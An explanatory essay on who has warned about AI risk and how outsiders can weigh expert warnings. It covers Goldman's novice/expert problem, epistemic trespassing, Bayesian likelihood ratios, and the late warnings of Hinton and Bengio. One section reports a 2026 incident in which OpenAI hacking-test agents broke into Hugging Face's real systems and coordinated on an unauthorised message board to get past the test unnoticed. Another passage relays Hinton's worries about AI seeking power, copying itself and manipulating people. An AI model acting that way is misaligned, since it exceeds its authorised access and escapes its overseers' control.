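# Early and late warnings about AI risk: who is believed, and what expert warnings do to public opinion

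## Who has warned about AI, when, and from what position?

Mathematicians gave the first warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) may do grave harm in the 1950s and 1960s, not long after the electronic computer was invented. After 2000 a small circle of specialists made the subject their main work. In 2023 several of the scientists who had built modern AI began giving warnings too, as did the heads of companies that sell it. By November 2026 one of those scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, had briefed American senators and spoken to the leaders of the European Union's member states. Most people who hear such warnings cannot check the technical claims, so they have to judge the warnings largely by who is speaking.

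A warner is anyone, of any profession, who publicly says that AI may do grave harm. Early warners did so before 2023. Late warners helped build modern AI and began to warn publicly only in 2023 or later. Company leaders, meaning the heads of firms that develop AI or sell the hardware for it, can be either, though some of the best known are early warners. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud or lost jobs. Warners often disagree about which of the two deserves attention.

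### The early warners

Alan Turing, whose work in the 1930s supplied much of the theory of the computer, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He warned that people should expect machines to take control at some stage (Turing, 1951). A panel discussion followed each guest's talk, and the regular panellists included university colleagues of Turing's.

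Norbert Wiener was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned his fellow scientists that a machine might work so fast towards a badly chosen purpose that nobody could stop it in time. Even then, he complained that people had "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put in. He replied that the checkers programs of the day could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

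I. J. Good, a British mathematician, held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory in 1965, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Unusually for someone warning about AI, Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

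The specialists came a generation or two later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and soon focused it on the danger of superhuman AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had been writing about the danger since 2002 and reached a wide readership with *Superintelligence* in 2014. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, began warning publicly the same year.

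Some early warners were building the technology at the time, or soon would be. Shane Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped found OpenAI later that year. Dario Amodei, who now heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Paul Christiano in 2016 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). At OpenAI, Christiano went on to develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback.

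A separate group of early warners studied what AI was already doing to people and had no interest in extinction. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics at Google, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with Emily Bender and another colleague. The paper is about the harms of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. (Mitchell is credited as "Shmitchell".) Gebru lost her post at Google in 2020, before the paper came out, and Mitchell lost hers soon after. Their case may help explain why other people at technology companies said nothing.

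### The turn of 2023

The first of three events between March and May 2023 was the publication of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity as a whole. The signatories of this "pause letter" asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, they said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter is dated 22 March. It had more than 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) reported on it a week later, and eventually more than 31,000.

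The letter's signatories were a very mixed group. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two heads of AI firms, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Among the researchers were Russell and Yoshua Bengio, whose institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs, and "loss of control of our civilization", and its notes cite both *Stochastic Parrots* and *Superintelligence*. Readers could not tell from the text why any given person had signed, and in Musk's case there was some reason to ask, since he started his own AI company that year.

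In early May, Hinton left Google at 75, after about a decade there. He, Bengio and Yann LeCun had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on artificial neural networks, which underlie today's AI systems. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, reported that Hinton had retired to speak more freely and was telling audiences that humanity's survival is at stake when "smart things can outsmart us". Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton. LeCun, then at Facebook's parent company Meta, disagreed. Fortune reported that month that he saw no point in regulating research, and he had argued for years that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate.

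Mitchell and Aidan Gomez criticized Hinton for different reasons. Mitchell was upset that he had not spoken out while he had influence at Google, especially when Gebru lost her job, and she said he was "skipping over" people whom AI was already hurting "to worry about something farther off". Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere and co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the design of today's language models, thought talk of extinction was detached from what the systems could do and harmful to practical policy. O'Brien notes that Hinton had invested in Cohere.

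Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published the CAIS statement. It is a single sentence. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", it runs, and then come the words "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has the notable ones sorted by standing:

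- the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind
- authors of the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, among them Russell and Bengio
- three winners of the Turing Award: Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman
- the scientists behind well-known systems, such as Ilya Sutskever for OpenAI's GPT models
- AI professors from Chinese universities, and academics who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

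Meta's leaders did not sign the CAIS statement. The three laboratory heads who did sign it had not signed the pause letter, which would have stopped their work for six months. The CAIS statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction might happen, and it makes no demand of anyone in particular, so they could sign it and keep training models. The signatures are good evidence that signatories took extinction risk seriously enough to lend their names, but poor evidence of anything more specific.

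### Late in public

Hinton and Bengio are the standard examples of late warners, but the date of a public warning shows only when someone spoke. A sincere speaker may have held the belief long before then. Hinton said he had to leave his employer to talk freely. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* comes with an explanation that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the short text was meant to make this easier. This suggests that some people had been holding back.

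Hinton, however, said in 2023 that he had "suddenly switched" his views. Bengio had spoken for years about lost jobs, automated weapons and biased data. He was late only on extinction risk, which he took up in 2023.

Each date in the table is for a first public warning or a well-known early one. "None evident" means no obvious financial stake in being believed.

| Warner | Date | Position | Interest at stake | Harm named |
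|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1951 | Mathematician, Manchester | None evident | Machines taking control |
| Norbert Wiener | 1960 | Professor of mathematics, MIT | None evident | Fast machines with a wrong purpose |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | Mathematician, Oxford | None evident; wanted the machine built | Machines beyond control |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Early 2000s | Co-founder of a research institute on the risk | Institute's funding and his own reputation | Extinction |
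| Nick Bostrom | 2002 | Philosopher, Oxford | Books and academic standing | Extinction |
| Shane Legg | 2011 | Co-founder of DeepMind | Career and wealth from AI | Extinction |
| Stuart Russell | 2014 | Professor of computer science, Berkeley | Books and academic standing | Loss of control |
| Sam Altman | 2015 | Head of OpenAI | Sells AI | Extinction |
| Dario Amodei | 2016 | Head of Anthropic | Sells AI | Accidents at first; later bioweapons and extinction |
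| Paul Christiano | 2016 | Former OpenAI researcher | Sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board | Accidents at first; later loss of control |
| Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell | By 2021 | AI ethics researchers, Google | Both lost their posts | Discrimination and other present harms |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 (present harms earlier) | Professor, Montreal | His life's work; past ties to Microsoft and IBM | Both kinds |
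| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | Google until 2023; University of Toronto | His life's work; left Google; a stake in Cohere | Extinction, loss of control |

### From July to November 2026

Open letters continued after 2023. The largest, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 2025, called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. About 134,000 people signed it, including Hinton and Bengio. People who warned of loss of control argued mostly from theory and laboratory tests until the summer of 2026, when they could cite an actual event.

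In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer on their own, could hack. The agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July, when the attack looked like the work of one or two agents. METR, a research institute that measures what AI systems can do, put the number at roughly 700 over six days, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to try to get past the test. When the full accounts came out on 26 August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known the attack was happening. METR and Redwood Research wrote the outside analysis together at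 OpenAI's request and looked only at the week from 7 to 13 July, so the account of what happened before and after comes from OpenAI's own report.

Warnings came from inside the industry in September. An Anthropic researcher warned of human extinction, and senior figures in the field backed him. According to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Amodei called for slower development, and OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX supported the call. Hinton thought this was better than nothing but not enough, because he wanted independent evaluators to test the models. He had just taken part in a closed briefing for senators, and he told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act.

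In early November he went further in an interview with the *Guardian*. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* quotes him as saying of AI, "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it". According to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he likened the Hugging Face incident to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and predicted a "Chernobyl" that year or the next, such as a temporary failure of financial or energy systems. Warnings of this kind rarely include a date. He also said that his reputation made him a spokesman and that he had a duty to use it.

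On 13 November he joined the EU's heads of state and government at an informal meeting in Dublin, the first at which they treated AI as a strategic topic in its own right, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026). A week later, Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that he was pleased that Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public, was warning about its own technology. But he told the *Guardian* that he did not trust Altman at all.

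Several of these warnings included numbers. P(doom) is the half-joking name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. These estimates are hard to compare because each depends on which event the speaker means, over how many years, and on what assumptions. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) has an example. In December 2024 Hinton put the risk of human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. In September 2026 Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. Spread evenly over the years, Hinton's figure comes to between 0.35 and 0.74% a year and Christiano's to about 5.3%, at least seven times as much. (Neither man claimed that the risk was even, and people could lose control without dying out.) In November, at a lecture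 series in Toronto which Hinton organises, Christiano put the risk at something like a coin flip if the laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened. That condition presumably explains much of the difference between 15% and 50%.

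## How can an outsider judge an expert's warning?

Nobody can check Christiano's 15% against a record of earlier AI catastrophes, because no such record exists. A listener hears Hinton say that humanity's survival is at stake, hears LeCun dismiss the idea, and does not know enough about neural networks to tell which of them is right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem. He compares the listener to a juror who has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can still ask whether each witness was really at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on people who claim expert knowledge, and he suggests five kinds of evidence:

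- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Most of what an expert says in an argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether it is true. Esoteric claims can still be easy to understand. Hardly anyone can say whether Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is right, though anyone can follow it. Outsiders can also watch how experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, Goldman counts that as some sign of the first expert's greater expertise. He puts much less trust in quick and smooth replies, since a practised debater can give those without greater expertise. Watching the debate works less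 well for extinction risk than for, say, a disputed drug, because both sides can always find something to say about a machine that nobody has built, and there is no trial to end the dispute.

Credentials reflect agreement among experts. A university certifies people who have mastered the methods its own experts think fundamental. Hinton's Turing Award is therefore excellent evidence that he understands neural networks, but there is no comparable prize for foreseeing what machines more capable than people would do. Counting the experts on each side can also mislead, because they may have copied one another.

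Goldman thinks an expert's interests are among the easier things for an outsider to discover. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs that look promising, which could innocently explain some of the gap, but the gap is large. A bias that runs through a whole field is much harder to spot. Researchers who study AI risk get more funding if people think the risk is serious, and researchers who build AI have reason to prefer that people think it is not. Asking either group's colleagues for a second opinion would not help much, because they have the same incentives.

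Goldman says that an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only someone with special knowledge can say whether it will happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it does. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things, especially when there were many possible answers, is probably not guessing. Extinction is about the worst case for this method, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast. If nothing has happened by 2040, the forecaster can say that it is still to come.

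That leaves predictions about nearer events, and there is some evidence on how much they help. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes, and the correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of the long-term risks was close to zero. I would not read too much into this result, since many of the 38 questions were about things like the price of hydrogen, and skill at forecasting those may have little to do with AI.

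The results on AI itself are more useful. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the experts did so by less. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how the organisers had hoped that debate and prize money would bring the two groups together on the size of the risks, and how the groups mostly failed to converge.

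### Is a builder of neural networks a forecaster?

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical researchers tested this and found that the doses did not work as he said. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of an epistemic trespasser, someone who is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where they lack competence. Ballantyne holds that expertise in a field requires enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it.

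Many questions need evidence or skills from more than one field, and Ballantyne calls these "hybridized". Whether AI will cause human extinction is one of them. The answer depends partly on how training shapes a system's behaviour, which is a machine learning question. It also depends on how well people can defend computers and power grids, how hard it is to make a pathogen, and what governments and companies do when something goes wrong. Hinton is an expert on the first of these but has no special expertise in the rest.

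Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, the trespasser's own evidence settles the question alone, or the trespasser's skills carry over. The first two aren't plausible here. Psychologists have studied when skills carry over. In one experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot at a target under water. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, but the new task was very similar to the old one. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. Researchers also told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, although the information they had didn't determine his age.

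Evidence from schoolchildren and puzzles is a weak guide to what an eminent scientist can do. Still, neural networks and the behaviour of governments are very different subjects. The obvious proof that someone's skills carry over from one to the other would be a good record in the new field, which experts speaking outside their own field do not usually have.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions about political events from experts over many years. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The experts did beat undergraduates. But neither years of experience nor forecasting inside their own field made them more accurate, according to Collins's summary in *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock also separated "hedgehogs", who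 apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who know many small things. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them.

Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics, so his results bear mainly on the political half of the question. Together with the tournament, they suggest giving builders more weight on what AI systems will soon be able to do than on how the world will respond. They do not suggest relying on the simple rule instead. The tournament's "no change" rule also did well, but partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and the same rule would be right about extinction every year until extinction happened.

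Ballantyne's standard applies equally to people who offer reassurance. LeCun and Gomez were also answering a hybridized question when they played down extinction risk. If both those who warn and those who reassure should be less confident, the listener ends up more uncertain, but not necessarily less worried.

Some writers also dispute the standard itself. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That is a fair question about extinction risk, which has no settled field to trespass on. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers accept, but add that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer.

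Ballantyne suggests that a trespasser either work with people from the other fields or make a conditional claim, saying what follows if another field shows that something is true. Hinton is well placed to say "If companies let systems like these run the power grid, nobody knows how to guarantee that they will stay under control," but not "There will be a disaster." Listeners can often split up a warning in this way themselves. They should also set aside any advice about what to do because, as the risk-communication specialist Sandman (2017) points out, technical experts deserve no special credibility on values and policy.

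### Putting numbers on a warning

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) casts doubt on whether outsiders can reach better justified judgements by assessing the experts. That may be right if the aim is to identify which expert is correct. An easier question is how much a warning should change the view of someone who was already unsure, and probability theory has a standard way to answer it.

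Bayes' rule is simplest when it uses odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a warning is the probability that the speaker would give it if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would give it if there were no danger. The listener in the table starts out believing there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. All the numbers in the table are invented.

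| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns fairly easily | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | About 7% |
| Seldom gives false alarms | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | About 21% |
| Warns either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 5% |

The speaker who seldom gives false alarms is more likely to miss a real danger than the one who warns fairly easily (50% against 40%), but a warning from the first speaker is still much stronger evidence of danger. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between a speaker's chance of warning when the danger is real and their chance of warning when it isn't, and a low rate of false alarms does most to raise that ratio.

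If a person's warning raises the listener's probability, that person's silence must lower it. When the speaker in the middle row says nothing, the ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.9, and the listener's probability falls from 5% to about 2.8%.

Two people who agree on how credible a warner is can still hold very different beliefs after hearing the warning, because the result also depends on what they believed before. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the 20% estimate to about 56% and the 0.12% estimate to about 0.6%. Raising the sceptical group's estimate even to 20% would take a ratio of about 208.

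### When several experts warn

Suppose two speakers both warn, and each has a ratio of 5. If they are independent, the listener multiplies the ratios to get 25 and ends at about 57%. If the second speaker repeats whatever the first says, the listener should stay at 21%.

Goldman proves that, in general, the weight of a second expert's agreement depends on the probability that they agree with the first when the claim is true, divided by the probability that they agree when it is false. A guru's disciple agrees in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the disciple adds nothing. Someone who goes along with the guru only 40% of the time also adds nothing if the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If the second speaker joins in with probability 0.7 when the danger is real and 0.35 when it is not, the ratio is 2, and the listener's probability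 that the danger is real rises to about 34%.

An expert can add weight to a colleague's warning by having evidence of their own, or by having examined the colleague's reasons closely enough that they would have noticed a mistake. The CAIS statement had more than 350 signatures on the day of release, but they were not independent evidence, because many of the signatories had read the same papers and tried the same chatbots, and some had worked together for years. If the signatures had been independent, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 for each would have given a combined ratio of about 300 trillion, enough to settle a question that is still open.

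A list of names also leaves out everyone who did not sign. Suppose two of ten independent experts, each like the one in the middle row of the table, give a warning and the other eight say nothing. A listener who hears only about the two would raise their estimate from 5% to 57%, while one who knows about all ten should lower it from 5% to about 1.2%. This assumes that the eight were free to speak, and the Center for AI Safety thought that many people were not. Surveys are a better guide to what the silent experts think, because they reach people who would never sign a letter.

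### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A statement against interest is a claim that disadvantages the speaker if people believe it. Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, draws the same distinction for changes of mind. When people adopt a belief because it benefits them, others have little reason to follow. There is more reason to follow those who change their minds despite a disadvantage to themselves, because they probably had strong reasons.

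The likelihood ratio shows why. A speaker who gains from alarm will be tempted to raise it when there is no danger, which lowers the ratio towards 1. A speaker who stands to lose their job will warn less often, but the drop should be greatest when their evidence is poor. Suppose the threat of losing the job cuts the chance of a warning from 0.5 to 0.3 if the danger is real, and from 0.1 to 0.02 if it is not. The ratio then rises from 5 to 15, and a listener who starts with a 5% probability of danger ends at about 44%. Woodard notes that if people had less to lose by changing their minds, more of them would do it, but each change would be weaker evidence.

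Shields (2025), in *On the Value of Changing Your Mind*, describes Daniel Bolnick, a biologist who asked for his published paper to be retracted after he found that its striking result came from faulty code. It is hard to think of a selfish reason to do that. Motives are less clear in the case of Avi Loeb, the Harvard astronomer who suggested that an alien craft might be in the solar system, which Bennington (2020) discusses in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*. Loeb was risking his reputation, so he may have had good evidence. But he was also getting a great deal of attention, and some people will risk a lot for that. Woodard makes a similar point about people who join cults. They give up a lot, but what they get in return may be worth more to them.

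So a listener has to work out what the speaker thinks they stand to gain or lose, which is difficult from a distance. Even when the speaker clearly stands to lose something, that is mainly evidence of sincerity, and a sincere speaker can still be making claims outside their expertise.

### What the timing of a warning adds

Woodard imagines two disagreements. In one, Alex and Brisa have always held opposite views. In the other, Alex used to agree with Brisa and then changed his mind. Most people would feel that Brisa has more reason to reconsider in the second case, even though Alex's present opinion is the same in both. Woodard argues that Alex evidently understood Brisa's reasons, since he once shared them, and gave them up anyway, so he has probably come across evidence or an argument that she has not. Bennington gives the example of Richard Muller, a physicist and climate sceptic who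 came to accept that the climate is warming and that humans are the main cause.

In terms of the likelihood ratio, someone who has dismissed a danger for years is unlikely to start warning about it if nothing has changed, so their false-alarm rate is low. But a conversion is weaker evidence if it isn't genuine. Woodard mentions nominees for the American cabinet who dropped awkward opinions just before their Senate hearings in 2025. The convert may also have reacted to something the listener has already taken into account. If a scientist changed their mind after using a chatbot that anyone can use, the only new information is how an expert interprets it, and three scientists who reacted to the same chatbot are not three independent witnesses. The number of people who have moved in the opposite direction matters too, and they tend to get less attention. Woodard says that Brisa has a reason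 to look into the question again, not that Brisa should adopt Alex's view.

A repeated warning gives a listener little new evidence. Suppose someone has warned of a danger every year for 20 years, and would do so again this year with probability 0.98 if the danger is real and 0.95 if it is not. A listener who thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real should raise that estimate to less than 5.2% after hearing the warning again. If the person retracted the warning instead, the listener's estimate should fall to about 2%. Repetition doesn't discredit the person or the claim, and the original reasons keep whatever weight they had, but the listener should not count them again each time the warning is repeated.

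Early warnings are harder to assess. Turing and Wiener were not following a fashion when they gave their warnings in 1951 and 1960, but they had never seen anything like a modern AI system. They relied on general reasoning about machines, so their warnings are about as credible as that reasoning, and being early does not make it any better.

An outsider can test an expert's warning by checking the predictions that came with it. If an early warner gave an event a 50% chance of happening by a certain date, everyone else gave it 10%, and it happened, the likelihood ratio is 5 in favour of the warner's way of thinking. If it did not happen, the ratio is about 0.56, which counts against the warner. Turing's prediction that machines would take control "at some stage" cannot be proved wrong in this way because it has no deadline.

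An outsider also needs to see which part of the reasoning a prediction tests. Most arguments for extinction risk need at least two claims: that AI will become extremely capable, and that people will then be unable to control it. Someone who foresaw the mathematical gold medal deserves credit only on the first claim. Hinton's "Chernobyl" prediction is closer to the second, and it has a deadline. But if it came true, it would be much better evidence that AI systems cause serious accidents than that they will end human life.

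## Does warning late count against Hinton and Bengio?

In 2023 Hinton and Bengio changed their minds mainly about how soon machines might match or outdo people. Both had thought this was at least several decades away, and both came to think it might happen in 5 to 20 years. That is a judgement about how fast AI is improving, the part of the question that builders of neural networks know best. Critics who hold their lateness against them, and especially against Hinton, mostly have a separate complaint, that he kept quiet at Google while his colleagues lost their jobs.

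### What changed their minds

Hinton started work on neural networks in 1972, as a graduate student in Edinburgh. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and it learns by adjusting the number, called a weight, that sets each connection's strength. According to Fortune (2023), Hinton had spent fifty years trying to make computer models learn a little like the brain does, and had realised only "very recently" that the big models were "actually much better than the brain".

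Hinton explained why in a talk at Cambridge in May 2023, and Bengio summarised the argument that August in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Digital computers calculate exactly, so any number of them can run identical copies of one network. Each copy can study different material and share what it learns by sending the others the changes to its weights. Brains cannot do this because no two have the same wiring. People have to put their knowledge into words, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second.

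A network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. Sending them at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years, while a link between computers at 100 billion bits a second would take less than three minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, since a good sentence can carry the gist of what someone has learned and most of those bits are not worth sending. Hinton concluded that an AI system built only on the principles of human intelligence would soon become more intelligent than people, because it could learn from so much more data.

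The argument is easy to follow and is about learning, Hinton's own subject. It does not show that such a system would do any harm, so he needed other arguments for that. Aktuálně.cz's *Putin by neváhal. Nobelista varuje před "docela děsivými" riziky umělé inteligence* reports that he told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that anyone who builds robots for a difficult task will want them to work out the intermediate steps for themselves. A robot might then find that gaining power, getting more energy for its chips or copying itself would help with almost any task. O'Brien reported that Hinton also worried that systems which have read every novel and all of Machiavelli will know how to manipulate people. Even if they cannot pull levers, Hinton said, "they can certainly get us to pull levers." These claims are less certain than the one about learning, because they also depend on how people would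 design, use and guard the machines.

Bengio already knew the argument for extinction risk when Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, having read it in draft. He says he understood the argument intellectually but didn't take in what it meant for his own career. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.

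When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. Then GPT-4 proved better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he thought neural networks most obviously lacked. He had argued in his papers that some ingredient was missing, and had been working for more than two years on a new method to provide this ability. Yet OpenAI had probably achieved the improvement with more computing power and longer training or better data, without changing anything fundamental. Bengio cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also began to read about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to guarantee control over an AI agent.

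Bengio's change of mind is a fairly good example of the kind that should carry weight. He had a definite expectation, had published reasons for it, and gave it up when a chatbot proved it wrong. But anyone could try that chatbot, and he and Hinton did not reach their views independently, since Bengio cites Hinton's Cambridge talk as one of his reasons. Their two changes of mind are therefore stronger evidence than one alone, but much less than twice as strong.

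On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Fortune quoted him as saying in the same interview, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". In his August essay, Bengio said he had never made the statement in the headline, to the BBC or anyone else. He may have been objecting to the way the headline tied the word to his life's work. He wrote that he had tried to describe how hard it is for people who have built their careers and identities on doing something useful to ask whether the work is dangerous. Also in August, he told Time that it was like finding out that you had been building a bomb.

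Bengio also thinks he knows why researchers avoid thinking about the risks. Most people want to see themselves as good, and it hurts to consider that their work may be destructive, so they settle for reassuring arguments. If he is right, people who build AI are biased towards reassurance, and Bengio became worried despite that bias. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he says that he would really like to be convinced that there is no need to worry.

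Feelings can also push an estimate too high. Bengio writes about his fear for a grandchild who was then 20 months old, and he accepts that his thinking is probably still biased in some way. Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that optimists put the chance of something bad happening at 5% and pessimists think it is certain, while mildly depressed people say perhaps 40% and are usually right. He added that he was mildly depressed himself. His theory favors the judgment of people in his own mood, and a listener can't tell how much mood affects either man's estimate.

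### Hinton's years at Google

Hinton had doubts about AI long before 2023. *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner*, by Olson, describes a 2015 *New Yorker* article in which Hinton told another researcher at a conference that politicians could use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he continued the research, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", echoing J. Robert Oppenheimer on the atomic bomb. In 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

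So the word "late" fits only part of what Hinton believed. By 2015 he was worried about what governments would do with AI and had said so to a colleague in front of a journalist, who reported it, but he had not campaigned about it. His belief that machines might soon be more intelligent than people came later. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years off, or even longer.

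In a column published the week that Hinton's departure became news, Olson argues that his warnings would have done more good several years earlier, when researchers "who didn't have retirement to fall back on" were raising the alarm. Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had not left to criticise Google, which had "acted very responsibly". Olson thinks this is only partly true. Google had held back its language model LaMDA for two years to make it safer and less biased, but it had also stifled criticism from its own staff.

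The charge that Hinton warned too late is weak on extinction risk. Someone who believes a danger is half a century away has little to disclose, and Hinton left Google within months of changing his mind. If he had still been saying "30 to 50 years" after using GPT-4, he would be a worse guide to AI. The charge is much stronger on misuse, which he worried about while Google was paying him. His change of mind is also awkward for people who rely on his expertise, because by his own account he was 75 before he realized he had misjudged the pace of progress in the field he knew best.

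The complaint about Gebru and Mitchell is more personal. Mitchell's criticism that he had not spoken up for Gebru came in the same week as his first warnings. Meredith Whittaker, who had organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for American military drones, made a similar one. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she describes Hinton's interviews as an "autumn-years redemption tour". She says that she never saw him at a rally, and that he offered no support when Google began to put pressure on the organisers. (Whittaker says that Google forced her out in 2019. Google says that she chose to leave.)

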